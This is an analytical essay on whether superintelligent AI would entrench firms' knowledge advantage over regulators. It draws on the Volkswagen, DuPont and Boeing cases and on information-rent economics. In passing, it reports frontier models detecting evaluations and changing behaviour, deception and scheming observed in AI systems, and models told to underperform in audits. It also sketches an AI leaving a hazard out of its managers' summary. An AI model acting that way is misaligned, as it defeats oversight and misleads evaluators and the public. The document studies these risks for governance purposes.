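# Would Superintelligent AI Make the Knowledge Gap Between Firms and Regulators Permanent?

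## The argument that superintelligent AI makes the gap permanent

Firms generally know more about their own products than their regulators do. A drug company has run the trials and a carmaker has tested the engine, while the regulator relies on what they hand over and what it can find out for itself. Regulators have still often caught up. One argument holds that superintelligent AI could end this pattern. In the past, a firm's lead was limited by what its own staff could do. A firm with a superintelligent AI that reliably did whatever its managers wanted would not have that limit, so it could stay ahead of its regulator permanently and widen its lead over time.

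A regulator here means a public body with legal power to set rules for firms, check compliance and penalise violations. An *information gap* exists when the firm holds facts that the regulator lacks, such as the results of an unpublished safety test. Disclosure can close this gap. An *expertise gap* exists when the regulator could not interpret the facts even if it had them all, so disclosure alone does not close it.

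Both occur in the oversight of AI today. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six governance arrangements and asked whether disclosure would restore oversight in each. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of a plain information gap. Its method is protected as a trade secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the owner released it. With the most advanced AI models, an evaluator who has full access to a model's internals and training logs may still be unable to tell how it will behave in use, partly because recent models often detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost also describes a problem that fits neither term. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and its reviewers can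 understand each one but do not have time to keep up with them all.

Rost rated the six cases by himself. He warns that the arrangements covering the most capable AI also have the weakest legal powers, so the comparison cannot show whether the trouble comes from the AI's capability or from the weak powers. He also observes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works. This limits the argument, which is about what regulators know and does not by itself show what they can control.

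*Superintelligent AI* is AI that far outperforms the best humans and human organisations at nearly all intellectual work. *Obedient AI* reliably does whatever the people in charge of it want. No company has yet built a system that meets both definitions.

### The premises and three possible conclusions

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A past firm's knowledge lived in a limited number of people, who made mistakes, talked to outsiders and changed jobs.
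2. Regulators could hire from the same pool of people and learn at the same speed.
3. An obedient superintelligent AI frees the firm from both constraints. It supplies expertise without human experts, and at a speed no human recruit can match.
4. The regulator gets no equivalent AI.

There are three separate claims about the gap: that it will be larger than before, that it will be permanent and that it will keep widening. They are separate because a larger gap can still close and a permanent one can stay the same size.

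Suppose the regulator receives every AI system the firm builds, exactly twelve months late. If the firm's AI improves by the same amount each year, the regulator always stays one year's improvement behind, so the gap is permanent but constant. If each year's improvement is double the last, the gap doubles every year, even though the delay stays the same. If improvement stops, because the technology has reached a limit or because nobody pays for more, the regulator catches up within a year.

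Each conclusion therefore needs its own support. A larger gap requires premises 3 and 4 to be true at the same time. A permanent gap requires premise 4 to stay true indefinitely, despite any leaks, changes in the law, or rival firms willing to sell the regulator something as good. That is a strong assumption about access to a product. A widening gap requires a claim about the pace of AI progress that is not among the four premises.

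Whether the gap lasts also depends on what the regulator needs to know. Once a regulator has established whether an additive is toxic at a given dose, a more capable AI adds little to the firm's advantage on that question. The gap keeps growing only where the firm's AI keeps producing new products, methods or risks faster than outsiders can examine them. The argument is therefore strongest for firms whose business changes quickly, especially AI developers, and weaker for firms that sell the same thing every year.

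### What the AI works out and what the managers understand

"The firm knows" can mean that its managers know something or that its AI has worked it out, a distinction that hardly mattered while firms consisted of people. Suppose a chemical company asks its AI for a cheaper solvent that passes every test the regulator requires. The AI finds one, but its calculations also show that the solvent breaks down over some years into a harmful compound that none of the required tests would detect. The managers asked only about cost and test results, so the one-page summary they read leaves this out, and production begins. The regulator receives accurate test results.

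The managers do not know everything the AI has worked out, and they may be scarcely better informed than the regulator. But they command the AI, which can act on knowledge they lack. In an ordinary company, somebody has to understand the chemistry before the company can profit from it. With an obedient AI, the managers need only say what they want and trust the AI to deliver it.

An inspector can put a chemist under oath or read the chemist's emails, but testimony will not reveal a hazard that no human at the company ever understood. Managers who prefer not to know about a hazard can easily stay ignorant by not asking the AI.

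Yet the same arrangement could give regulators access to knowledge that human firms kept from them, because the AI that now holds it can answer questions at any hour and has no career to protect. A law that entitled the regulator to question the AI, and required the company to instruct it to answer truthfully, might let officials understand the company as well as its managers do, or better if the officials asked better questions. But an obedient AI answers the regulator truthfully only if the people in charge of it want it to, so much depends on whom the AI obeys and whether anyone outside the company can verify its instructions.

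### Who has argued for which premise

Most of the support for the premises comes from two works, neither of which is mainly about regulators. The first is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, on how a small group might use AI to seize control of a state. The second is *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), a long essay on the dangers of AI by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

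Forethought makes the best case for premise 1, or for part of it. Leaders of every kind have depended on other people, who could refuse an order or report it. The report then describes how AI would end that dependence, which is the core of premise 3. Once AI systems can do AI research, a chief executive could replace the researchers with systems loyal to one person, and a small group could go on building better models with no other human involved. The report boldly estimates that if AI systems became as efficient as the human brain, companies could by 2030 probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock. Amodei similarly describes millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and each more able than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts this with human staff, writing "Humans don't scale" in *On The Adolescence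 of Technology*, a critique of Amodei's essay.

Both works pay much less attention to mistakes. Premise 1 includes the claim that past firms often misunderstood their own products, and premise 3 holds only if the AI does better. It presumably would, but Amodei concedes that the response time of the physical world may limit such an AI. If a product's harm takes twenty years to appear, the firm's AI can predict it earlier and more accurately than a regulator could, but it cannot observe the harm any sooner.

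The argument also assumes that the AI would obey the firm, which is contestable. Amodei imagines that his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could be anything from completely obedient to alien in its motives, and he lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours that AI systems have already shown. Forethought expects pressure on companies to build systems that respect the law and ethical norms as well as their bosses' instructions, though it thinks a determined leader might overcome that pressure. If the AI did not obey, the argument in its present form would fail, but the regulator would then face a system that the firm could not control either.

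Neither Forethought nor Amodei defends premise 2, and the present state of government casts some doubt on it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, cites a finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States, and cites uncompetitive pay as an obstacle to hiring more. It adds that firms do offer regulators their expertise, but mixed with the firms' own interests. If regulators already struggle to recruit from the common pool, then part of the expertise gap predates superintelligent AI and has a familiar cause, which weakens the contrast between a manageable past and an unmanageable future. A legislature can raise salaries today, but under premises 3 and 4 no salary would buy what the regulator lacked, and that would be new. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes the more general point that theories of governance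 assume those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds.

Amodei's most direct statement about firms concerns the present. He ranks AI companies fourth among the actors who might misuse AI to take power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and non-democratic countries with large datacentres. He admits that this is "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of such a company, but AI companies train the most advanced models and "have the greatest expertise on how to use those models". Since Amodei is well placed to observe this, his statement is good evidence of an expertise gap in 2026, but it is not evidence that the gap will last. In the same passage he says that the main things companies lack are the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, which a government could use to compel a company to share what it has.

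Amodei's essay discusses a widening gap between countries. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so he sees a risk of a "runaway advantage" in which the leader increases its lead and others find it hard to catch up. Forethought makes a similar point about delays in releasing models. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of months could mean an enormous difference in capability (the doubling case in the arithmetic above). Zvi goes further and objects that Amodei implicitly assumes progress mostly stops at the level of geniuses, when a datacentre full of geniuses would immediately start improving itself.

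The argument about rival countries may apply more or less strongly to regulators. A rival country has AI developers of its own, whereas most regulators have none and would begin further behind. But a government has legal authority over companies in its territory, which no rival country has, and it can demand or buy access. Neither work quite claims that the gap would be permanent. Forethought writes of exclusive access "for an extended period of time", and Amodei of a leader who "may be difficult to catch up with".

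That leaves premise 4, on which permanence depends. Forethought gives several reasons to expect it to hold unless somebody intervenes. The cost of training limits the number of companies at the frontier. Those companies will withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons, so outside auditors may have to examine a leading company's systems with weaker AI than the company itself uses. Executives might even instruct a model to underperform in tests to hide how far behind outsiders were. To prevent this, the report recommends that companies share powerful capabilities with auditors, government AI safety institutes, the executive and the legislature. It also proposes giving trusted outsiders the same access as the company's executives for general intellectual and strategic work. If governments wrote these recommendations into law and companies complied, premise 4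 would be false. Amodei gives a reason to adopt them when he writes, with autocracies in mind, that defences against powerful AI "will only be possible with comparably powerful AI".

Obtaining the facts is a more modest aim for regulators than obtaining an equivalent AI, but companies resist even that. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observes that AI companies have no clear business interest in disclosing some details of their training practices, although regulators probably need them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines systems that companies use only in-house, which are the hardest for outsiders to see. The paper grants that companies have a legitimate worry that anything they disclose may leak to competitors, but it calls the resulting ignorance among regulators "not inevitable". A disclosure law could close this information gap and still leave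 officials with documents they could not interpret.

Amodei has since asked for more than disclosure. In June 2026 he wrote of the need to activate a "slow and rickety policy apparatus", as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts, and called for mandatory testing of models by a qualified third party. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with safeguards against misuse of that power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would revive accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A third party can carry out such a test only if it can recognise a dangerous model. The proposal therefore depends on premise 4 being false, or at least on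 outsiders being able to keep up well enough, using their own abilities or AI obtained from somebody else.

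## Past cases: how long firms knew more than regulators, and what ended it

The first two premises concern the past, so past cases can test them. If they are right, firms used to lose their lead over regulators because their employees made mistakes, told others what they knew or changed jobs, and because regulators could hire equally capable people. It is usually hard to tell when such a lead began and ended, since few firms tell outsiders what they knew and when they learned it. But prosecutors, plaintiffs or legislators obtained internal records that give good enough dates in three cases: Volkswagen's diesel cars, the PFAS chemicals of DuPont and 3M, and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Here a firm counts as knowing something once the employees responsible for the matter know it, and a regulator counts as knowing it once the officials who need the information have it.

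### Volkswagen's emissions software

Before selling a new model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get it, the maker drives the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The main schedule takes about 31 minutes. The maker must also disclose any part or software that alters how the emission controls work, and the EPA refuses to certify a car with a *defeat device*, which weakens those controls in normal driving. The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, explains in its audit *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) that rollers and a fixed schedule make a test reproducible. They also let engineers write software that recognises the test.

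Volkswagen's engineers did so in 2006, while designing a diesel engine for the American market. Stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, were to take effect there in 2007. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen later accepted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors realised they could not build an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers. Their teams wrote software that ran the emission controls properly when it detected the official test schedule and cut them back at other times. On 17 May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function existed purely to beat the test and could not be used in the American cars. More engineers objected that autumn. In November a supervisor listened to a briefing on the software, ordered the project to continue and told those present, in effect, not to get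 caught. The software went into cars from the 2009 model year onwards, and the scheme eventually covered about 590,000 American vehicles, according to the Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

Volkswagen did not fully understand its own cheating software. In 2012 parts began to fail in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the exhaust system than it could bear. They presented this in a document to two supervisors, who told them to destroy it. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests by adding a check on the steering wheel's angle, because nobody turns the wheel when a car is tested on rollers. Some of them again raised concerns, but a supervisor approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update improved the cars.

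That same spring, researchers from West Virginia University were driving two of Volkswagen's diesels around California with a gas analyser on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the tests because diesels in Europe were polluting more on the road than in the laboratory. It hoped that cars sold under the stricter American limits would show European legislators that clean diesels were feasible. The researchers were not looking for cheating. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team proposed a set of options costing about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

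For that money the team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW between March and May 2013. They drove five set routes through three city centres, on a motorway and up a mountain road, and took the Passat on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The BMW met the standard on every route except the mountain road, where its emissions exceeded the limit about tenfold. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.04. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because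 the team ran the road tests with engines already warm. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

Regulators got an explanation only fifteen months after the measurements were published. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. CARB ran further tests and asked increasingly specific questions, but the company blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered repairs that did not address the cause. The talks changed only when the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee departed from a script supervisors had approved the day before and told CARB that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. A supervisor formally admitted on 3 September that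 the cars had a defeat device, and the EPA published its notice of violation on 18 September.

Even a regulator that knew what to look for could be misled. In January 2015 CARB asked whether Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels, which Audi had developed, had the same problem. On 24 March Audi employees gave a presentation that left out the defeat device, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The EPA issued a notice about those engines in November 2015. Volkswagen denied the allegation that day, but less than three weeks later Audi admitted to at least three undisclosed functions.

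This gap was almost entirely one of information rather than expertise. The EPA had issued guidance on defeat devices in 1972 and brought a case against Volkswagen over two of them in 1974, which the company settled for $120,000, as Carder and colleagues recall. The agency gave its auditors three reasons for missing the later cheat: diesels were a very small share of the cars on the road and did not seem to need special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and the EPA relied wholly on the standard schedules. It did not cite a lack of competent engineers. The auditors found that the vehicle office recruited and kept good staff, although they were judging the office as it stood in 2017 and 2018. Premise 2 therefore holds up reasonably well here, yet even with capable engineers, the EPA took nine years to discover that Volkswagen was using a kind of trick the agency had known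 about for decades.

### PFAS at DuPont and 3M

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and break down extremely slowly in the environment and the human body. DuPont bought one of them, PFOA (also called C8), from 3M and used it from 1951 to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. Both companies studied its effects on animals and on their workers, and most of what outsiders know about those studies comes from documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained by suing DuPont.

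In *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff compared 39 of those documents with the published science. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care". A 1970 company document described C8 as "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 DuPont's laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a PFOA salt, and both died within two days. 3M's researchers found the chemicals in fish in the 1970s, according to a recent medical review, *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*.

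Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community. That figure is too high for some of the effects. Their literature review includes a 1980 paper in which 3M's medical director reported fluorochemicals in workers' blood, and several animal studies published in the 1980s that found liver damage. Forty years fits better for harm to people, which they write nobody established publicly until 2011. DuPont also could not have told the EPA anything in 1961, because the agency did not exist until December 1970, and the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires companies to report such findings, dates from 1976.

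The gap with the best-documented dates began after that law was in force. By 1981 the companies had asked female employees about their pregnancies. Of eight pregnancies among DuPont's workers, two had ended in babies with defects of the eye or face, and a third child had C8 in its umbilical-cord blood. Eight pregnancies are far too few to prove that C8 caused the defects, but the blood result showed that it passes from mother to foetus. DuPont moved women out of areas where they would be exposed to it, and told its staff that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by C8 at DuPont.

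The EPA had animal data on this point but none from humans. According to *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama 2005), a memorandum by the EPA's head of enforcement, DuPont had the result on 15 June 1981, and the agency learned of it nearly twenty years (7,204 days) later, on 6 March 2001, when Bilott sent it copies of his documents. The same documents showed that by 1987 DuPont understood that tap water near the plant contained more PFOA than its own community guideline allowed. DuPont confirmed this in 1988 and again in 1991.

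The EPA had two good opportunities to find out sooner. Beginning in 1991, it invited chemical companies to search their files for findings they should have reported and to settle on favourable terms. DuPont took part and signed a settlement in October 1996, but kept the human data in its files. In May 1997 the EPA asked the company, under a waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont answered within about a month and left out the 1981 result. Agency staff did not confirm the omission until early 2004, when they reviewed the permit records.

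A private lawsuit succeeded in getting DuPont's research. Bilott first sued the company in 1998 over waste dumped on a client's property. In American civil cases each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents, and he used that power to obtain the research. He did not have to repeat any of it because DuPont's toxicologists had already written their conclusions in plain English. Some of the documents were so frank that, as Gaber and colleagues note, executives had wanted one memo destroyed.

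The EPA filed complaints against DuPont in 2004 and settled the following year for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of spending on research and school science. ENR reported that DuPont agreed "without any admission of liability". The maximum penalty for the pregnancy data alone was in theory about $184 million, but a five-year limit on civil penalties weakened the EPA's bargaining position. If a judge had counted only the violations within five years of the complaint, that maximum would have fallen to about $16.6 million, and the maximum on some of the other charges would have fallen to zero. DuPont therefore paid less per year of silence because it had stayed silent for so long.

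The complaints brought out more information. DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of papers in December 2004 and January 2005, and the agency found in them three rat studies from 1997 that the company should have reported. According to Nakayama, other companies also began sending in noticeably more safety information.

Even with DuPont's documents, the EPA did not know how dangerous PFOA was. In 2005 the agency still did not fully understand how people were exposed to it, and part of the settlement paid for independent laboratories to test whether nine of DuPont's products broke down into PFOA. In 2016 the agency advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion. In 2022 it cut the figure for PFOA to 0.004. DuPont had hidden important findings, but it did not fully know how dangerous PFOA was either. Part of the apparent gap between firm and regulator was ignorance they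 shared, which research slowly reduced.

The evidence in this case is clearly biased. The archive is small, and a lawyer gathered it to win lawsuits, so it probably contains the most damaging papers and few reassuring ones. This bias matters for judging DuPont's motives but much less for the dates, since Nakayama's chronology of what the EPA had received and when is based on the agency's own files.

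### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall, according to Courthouse News. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first version of the aircraft on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group was separately responsible for deciding how much new training pilots would need.

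In or around November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots discovered that MCAS could operate across a wider range of conditions than before. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing later admitted that the two had deceived the FAA's evaluation group about the range of speeds at which the software could act. As a result, the group removed every mention of MCAS from its July 2017 report. Manuals and training materials for U.S. airlines therefore omitted it too, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Boeing has said that other employees told other FAA officials about the wider range. If so, some people at the FAA knew about it while the office that needed the information did not, and a gap of this kind can open inside a regulator without any difference in expertise.

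A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157, as Lincoln Daily News recounts in *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal charge, *United States of America v. The Boeing Company*, dates the deception from about November 2016 to at least December 2018. The gap lasted about two years, and the first crash exposed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying until 13 March 2019, so the exposure did not prevent the second crash.

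Boeing had also misunderstood its own aircraft. It assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would recognise a malfunction and correct it, as JURIST reports in *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). According to Business Jet Traveler, the congressional investigators judged that Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond were faulty. Some people at Boeing doubted that the software was safe, but the company dismissed their concerns or dealt with them inadequately, according to AirInsight's summary of the findings (2020). The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the investigators' report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), in which they blame Boeing's engineers, its managers and the FAA together. A bipartisan report might have divided the blame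 differently, but the crashes leave little doubt that the assumption about pilots was wrong.

Years before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly if MCAS activated without a command. In a 2012 simulator test, one of the company's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to such an activation and found the result "catastrophic", according to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing did not share this with the FAA.

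Disclosing that result might have been enough to make the FAA question the assumption, so this was at least partly an information gap. But one test pilot's slow response does not establish how airline pilots would behave. Someone still had to recognize what the result implied and test ordinary pilots on the failure in a simulator. Greater expertise at the FAA could have helped with that, more clearly than in the other two cases. However, the FAA had allowed Boeing employees to perform some certification tasks, as Plane & Pilot notes in *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Instead of hiring its own experts, as premise 2 supposes, the FAA relied partly on experts who remained on Boeing's payroll.

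The case also complicates premise 3. A superintelligent AI at Boeing might well have used the 2012 warning to predict confidently that pilots would not react in time. Boeing would have had strong reasons to act on that prediction, because the crashes grounded its best-known product and the criminal settlement alone cost more than $2.5 billion. When a product's failures hurt its maker, a better-informed firm can make the public safer even if the regulator falls further behind, provided its managers act on what they learn. By contrast, nitrogen oxides and PFOA harmed people who had no quick way to trace the harm to the company. A better-informed Volkswagen would have avoided the damaged exhaust systems of 2012, and its cheating might have lasted longer.

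### How long the gaps lasted and who ended them

| What the firm knew | Firm knew | Regulator knew | Time between | Who or what ended the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen: software detected emissions tests | May 2006 | August 2015 | 9 years 3 months | University researchers' road tests, then CARB's questions and the threat to refuse certificates, then an employee's disclosure |
| DuPont: PFOA passes from mother to foetus | June 1981 | March 2001 | 19 years 8 months | Robert Bilott, with documents from a lawsuit |
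| DuPont: tap water near its plant exceeded its own guideline | 1987 | March 2001 | About 14 years | Robert Bilott, with documents from a lawsuit |
| DuPont: three rat studies of related chemicals | July and August 1997 | December 2004 | About 7 years | EPA complaints, after which DuPont handed over its files |
| Boeing: MCAS could act over a wider range of speeds | November 2016 | After the crash of October 2018 | About 2 years | The Lion Air crash |
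| Boeing: a test pilot's slow response to an MCAS fault was catastrophic in a simulator | 2012 | After the crashes | At least 6 years | The two crashes and the investigations that followed |

Regulators took between two and nearly twenty years to catch up. The longest delays involved a chemical whose effects are slow and hard to trace, and the shortest involved an aircraft whose failure nobody could overlook. These cases are famous, and less famous ones were often shorter. The EPA Office of Inspector General lists earlier enforcement cases over hidden emission controls or diagnostic faults. The time from the first affected model year to the year of the case was one year for Volkswagen in the 1970s, one for Ford, three for Honda, four for General Motors and seven for Toyota. By the same count, the diesel scandal took six years. The table gives nine because it includes the time Volkswagen spent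 designing the engine before selling any.

The breakthroughs in these cases came from road tests by a university, papers that a plaintiff's lawyer extracted, and an air crash. No regulator caught up by matching the firm's expertise. Regulators contributed mainly through their legal powers. CARB could not work out from outside why the cars polluted, but it could refuse to let Volkswagen sell them, and DuPont opened its files after the EPA took it to court. Rost made this point about shutting a system down without understanding it, and in these cases officials also used such power to obtain the understanding.

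These cases partly support Premise 1. People at past firms did make mistakes, and one at Boeing was fatal. But the leaks the premise relies on were few and late. Engineers at Volkswagen objected in 2006, 2007, 2012 and 2013, always to their own superiors. The first of them to tell a regulator did so after nine years, when university researchers had already published the measurements. The decisive information didn't reach the regulator through someone changing jobs in any of the three cases. Written records, which the premise omits, did matter. A firm made of many people has to write things down so that one department can act on what another has learned, and the emails of 2006 and the toxicologists' reports survived long enough for a court to demand them.

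Premise 2 is broadly true of the EPA, but experts on the regulator's staff comparable to the firm's did not close the gap in these cases, so losing them would matter less than the argument suggests. Expertise outside the firm still mattered. The West Virginia team could recognise an absurd exhaust reading because they had the same training as the engine's designers, and anyone who read DuPont's reports could follow them because humans had written them for other humans. Whether measurement, compelled documents and accidents would still expose a firm run by a superintelligent AI is a separate question.

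Catching up once also did not guarantee that a regulator would stay caught up, because the firm went on producing new facts after the regulator had learned one. Volkswagen's 1974 settlement did not prevent the software of 2006. DuPont paid another $3.3 million some years after its record penalty, again for failing to report possible risks from its chemicals, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The U.S. Department of Justice later determined that Boeing had breached its 2021 settlement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

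### Gaps that nobody has found

The table includes only knowledge gaps that ended. A gap that a firm has kept to this day does not appear in court records, so a search for past cases will not find it. The table therefore shows how long discovery took when it happened, but it cannot show how often gaps are discovered.

Such a table can mislead because it includes only the secrets that came out. Suppose that a hundred firms each begin hiding something in the same year, and that each secret has a 10 per cent chance of coming out in any given year. After twenty years, about 88 are out, and those took seven years on average. If the chance is only 2 per cent, about 33 are out, and those took ten years on average. A historian who sees only the exposed secrets might think the two cases much alike, even though about 12 secrets are still hidden in the first and 67 in the second.

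Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. ICCT (2020), the organisation that commissioned the Volkswagen tests, lists among the open questions about vehicle pollution whether there are defeat devices that nobody has identified. Some evidence suggests that there were more than a few hidden gaps. After 2015 the EPA began testing cars on the road and on unannounced schedules. It soon caught at least one other manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, which it accused in January 2017 of using an illegal device in diesel vehicles from the 2014 to 2016 model years. West Virginia University (2017) described road tests in which its engineers found nitrogen oxides at 3 to 20 times the standard. Those vehicles had passed the official tests, so if Volkswagen's software had stayed hidden, the EPA would have had no particular reason to look at them. The rise in safety reports from chemical companies after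 the DuPont complaint also suggests hidden gaps, since at least some of that information must have been in company files already.

The record also omits cases in which regulators learned of a problem quickly. When a company reports a hazard promptly, or an inspector finds a fault in the first week, there is no scandal and usually no published chronology. Choosing famous cases therefore exaggerates both how long the delays lasted and how often outsiders ended them. The Fiat Chrysler case may be more typical. The EPA accused the company about three years after the first affected model year, having adopted the kind of portable equipment that outsiders had used to expose Volkswagen.

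Past cases show that regulators can catch up with firms that knew far more than they did, sometimes after decades, but they don't show how often this happens or that it always does. The record would also not reveal a change for the worse. If superintelligent AI allowed firms to keep secrets indefinitely, the public would see fewer scandals, which is also what it would see if firms had become more honest.

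## Economic models of a regulator who knows less than the firm

Volkswagen, DuPont and Boeing each kept a regulator ignorant for years, and other people were harmed as a result. Those cases do not show how much a regulator generally loses by knowing less than a firm, or whether it loses more as the firm's knowledge advantage grows. Economists have studied both questions since the early 1980s, mostly with monopolies such as electricity, water and telephone companies in mind. In several of their models, the public's loss stays limited however large the firm's advantage becomes, but this result depends heavily on what the regulator does not know.

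### What a firm earns by keeping its costs secret

Suppose a city wants a new water main that is worth $120 million to its residents. Only one firm can build it, at a cost of either $20 million or $60 million. The firm knows which, but the regulator knows only that the two are equally likely. The regulator makes a single offer, which the firm can accept or reject.

If the regulator offers 60, the firm accepts whether its cost is 20 or 60, and the public gains 120 − 60 = 60. If the regulator offers 20, a high-cost firm refuses, so the public gains 100 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 50. The regulator should therefore offer 60. If it knew the firm's cost, it would pay exactly that amount, and the public would gain 100 or 60, an average of 80.

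The regulator's ignorance costs the public 20 on average, and that money goes to the firm. Half the time, the firm has low costs and receives 60 for work that costs it 20, so it keeps 40 that an informed regulator would not have paid. Economists use the term *information rent* for the gain a firm keeps because the regulator does not know what the firm knows.

A single offer of 60 is crude because a firm that accepts it reveals nothing about its cost. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out the best that a regulator can do with more elaborate terms. The regulator announces which price and subsidy will follow from each cost the firm might report, and then asks for the report. The terms must never reward the firm for misreporting or force it into a loss. Within those limits, the regulator chooses the terms that maximise a weighted sum of the firm's profit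 and the consumers' surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, reduce the model to two possible costs. For example, suppose consumers would take 10 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for every dollar on the price. Each unit costs the firm either $2 or $4 to make, with equal probability. The regulator cares only about consumers, who pay for any subsidy and receive any tax.

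An informed regulator would set the price equal to the firm's unit cost. If an uninformed regulator asked the firm for its cost and set the price to match, a firm with a cost of $2 would claim $4, sell 6 units at that price and keep $12. The best terms instead let the firm choose between selling at $2 with a subsidy of $8 and selling at $6 with a tax of $8. A firm with a cost of $2 makes $8 either way, so it gains nothing by posing as a high-cost firm. A firm with a cost of $4 would lose $8 on the first option and break even on the second. The regulator can therefore infer the firm's cost from its choice.

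The price of $6 looks perverse, because a high-cost firm needs only $4. Its purpose is to make lying less profitable. A low-cost firm that poses as a high-cost one gains $2 on every unit it sells, and at $6 it sells 4 units instead of 6, so the regulator can keep it honest with $8 instead of $12. The price of this is that consumers overpay whenever the cost really is high. Armstrong and Sappington give the general formula for the mark-up:

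mark-up = φ/(1 − φ) × (1 − α) × Δc

Here φ is the probability that the cost is low, Δc is the difference between the two costs, and α is how much the regulator values a dollar of profit relative to a dollar for consumers. In the example, the mark-up is 1 × 1 × $2, or $2. Consumers end up with $20 on average. They would have $25 if the regulator knew the cost, and $19 if the regulator set every price at cost and paid the firm the full $12 to report its cost honestly.

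If the regulator valued profit as highly as consumers' surplus (α = 1), the mark-up would disappear. The regulator could then promise the firm all of the consumers' surplus as a subsidy, and the firm would choose the efficient price on its own, but it would collect the entire benefit. Even this scheme requires the regulator to know what the product is worth to consumers.

A regulator can also lack information without being worse off. Armstrong and Sappington, in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, compare several standard cases and find that small changes in what the regulator doesn't know can remove the rent entirely. Suppose that, in the example above, everyone knows that equipment with a running cost of $2 a unit costs $14 more to install than equipment with a running cost of $4. The regulator offers to set the price at the reported running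 cost and reimburse the matching installation cost. A firm with the lower running cost that reported the higher one would gain $12 on its sales but lose $14 of reimbursement. A firm with the higher running cost that reported the lower one would gain $14 of reimbursement but lose $16 on its sales. Neither firm has a reason to lie, so the regulator gets the same result as it would with full knowledge.

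All these schemes depend on the regulator keeping its promises. A low-cost firm reveals that its costs are low by choosing the low price, and a regulator that could then change the terms would be tempted to cancel the subsidy. A firm that expected this would hide its costs from the start.

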